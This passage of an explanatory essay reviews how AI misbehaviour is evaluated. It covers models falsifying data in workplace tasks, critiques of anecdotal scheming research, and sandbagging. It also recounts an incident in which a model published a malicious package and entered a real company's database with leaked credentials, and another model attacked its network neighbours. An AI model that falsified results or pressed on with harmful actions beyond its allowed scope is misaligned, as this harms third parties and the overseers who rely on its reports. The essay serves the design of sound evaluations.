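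Details of the story also affected how often models misbehaved. In two of the tasks, the model checks experimental data against a statistical threshold and writes up the result. Models manipulated the data in 66.7 percent of runs when the write-up was for a journal, but in only 4.5 percent when it was for the renewal of a research grant. An evaluator who ran only one of these tasks would have reported either a serious problem or almost none, depending on the task.

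Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs. Of the 11 models with violations, seven called at least 82 percent of their own violations unethical, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of the misconduct. But judging a finished run is easier than noticing a problem during the work, and the models may not have made that judgement at the time.

### Anecdotes and missing controls

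Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects produced striking anecdotes, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically recorded his chimpanzee's exchanges, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues worry that evaluators similarly prompt misbehaviour when they write elaborate stories in which the bad act is the obvious next step.

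They argue that much of the evidence is anecdotal, that many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions, that the theory is vague about what would count as scheming, and that researchers describe the results in language that assumes the models have intentions. One of their examples is a much-repeated story in which GPT-4 deceived a gig worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested the gig-work site and used it on GPT-4's behalf, because GPT-4 couldn't browse the web.

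In discussing controls, Summerfield and colleagues describe a study of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. The researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, as one would expect if models follow instructions. For conflicts between goals, Summerfield and colleagues propose a harmless equivalent, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If it wavers between desserts as often as it wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, the wavering is little evidence of self-preservation.

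Summerfield and colleagues also anticipate the objection that a single case is enough if the concern is the worst that could happen. They reply that without repetition nobody can tell a tendency from an accident, just as one bad line call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats. They partly accept another objection, that models change so fast that complete controls could make a study late.

A more serious reply is that a model can still do harm when it is obeying its prompt. Companies that deploy models write the prompts, and they routinely set demanding targets without meaning that the model should do anything to meet them. Summerfield and colleagues accept that an obedient model could do damage, but they consider it much less worrying than one that forms harmful goals by itself, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. But models don't always follow such instructions. In the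 workplace tasks of Li and colleagues, the system prompts stated the ethical and legal rules, and 11 of the 12 models broke some of them.

The right response still depends on why the model misbehaved. Clearer instructions and tighter permissions may be enough if it was obeying its prompt, but a model disposed to misbehave needs different training or needs to be kept out of certain jobs.

Some of the criticism is out of date. SchemeArena has 400 scenarios and the workplace benchmark has paired prompts, so neither relies on anecdotes. Taylor and Bergen, who found that models lied unprompted when the payoffs favoured it, say they chose their design partly because earlier work lacked controls. Vague definitions are still a problem, as SchemeArena's treatment of assigned goals shows.

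### Models that believed a false prompt

In 2026, Claude models did real harm after a prompt told them something false. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during tests of hacking skill. The prompts told the models to break into a fictional target and said that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a real company's database.

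The model began attacking because it had orders to, and the people who wrote the prompt were wrong about the environment, but obedience does not explain why it continued. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of output on its own, judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said that the systems were real in about 1 percent of its steps.

Anthropic then reran the model from points in the transcript with edited evidence, which works as a set of control conditions:

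- Stronger signs of a real system, added just before the model committed to publishing the package, raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. It still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 percent of runs.
- An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route every time, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.
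- A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the latest message, but only 40 percent of the time when it came three turns earlier.

Mythos 5 heeded the unambiguous statement, which a model indifferent to real harm would have ignored. But it did not reconsider earlier, as the evidence mounted, which a model that merely trusted its instructions should have done. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly, but found no goal beyond the task and no attempt to hide what the model had done. GPT-5.2 similarly kept following an outdated rule about which opponent was weaker, though in Mythos 5's case the mistake affected other people.

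Different wording in the prompt would also have helped in another incident, in which an internal research model lost its assigned target and began attacking its neighbours on the network. When Anthropic reran the model with a new instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding the target gone. The original prompt had not given it that option, so some of the pressure to continue came from the test itself.

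These reruns start from transcripts that already contain the model's earlier actions, which may have made it more likely to continue. Anthropic also rebuilt the scenario from the beginning as an actual simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was correct. The 30 percent figure may therefore overstate or understate how often they would do this on a real network.

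### Which comparisons to run

The simplest control is the same test without the goal. In SchemeArena, the difference between the two conditions was roughly 40 to 60 points, and only that difference can count as an effect of the goal. Deleting the sentence that states the goal also makes the prompt shorter and less dramatic, so replacing it with a neutral sentence of similar length is safer.

Reversing the goal is a stricter test because the prompt keeps its urgency. If a model falsifies a report when its goal is to stay in service, and also when its goal is to hand over to a successor, the goal isn't the reason. The evaluator should then look for the cause in the story.

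Every version also needs several wordings, since a few lines of a prompt were enough to move prices in simulated markets. Some of these should change the story as well as the sentences, because changing the story affected results in MoralSim much more than paraphrasing did. Fifty runs of one wording mostly measure the effect of that wording, so an evaluator can conclude more from ten wordings with five runs each. Reporting the range of results as well as the average would have revealed the gap between the journal and the grant application.

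Changing the units of a payoff can show whether a model is reacting to the numbers themselves. If a model cheats for 500 cents but not for $5, it is responding to how the prompt is written, because the amount is the same. Multiplying every payoff is a less reliable test, because the model may have a fixed dislike of cheating that a larger gain could outweigh.

These comparisons mean little if the model misread the incentive, so evaluators need manipulation checks here, as they do for clean results. Removing or reversing the goal can't separate obedience from a disposition to misbehave, so evaluators also need a version of the prompt that keeps the reward but says plainly that an honest failure is acceptable. Suppose a fifth of models are badly disposed, and adding that sentence cuts misbehaviour among ordinary models from 80 to 5 percent but leaves it at 90 percent among badly disposed ones.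 A model that misbehaved under the new prompt would then have an 82 percent chance of being badly disposed, compared with 22 percent under the original.
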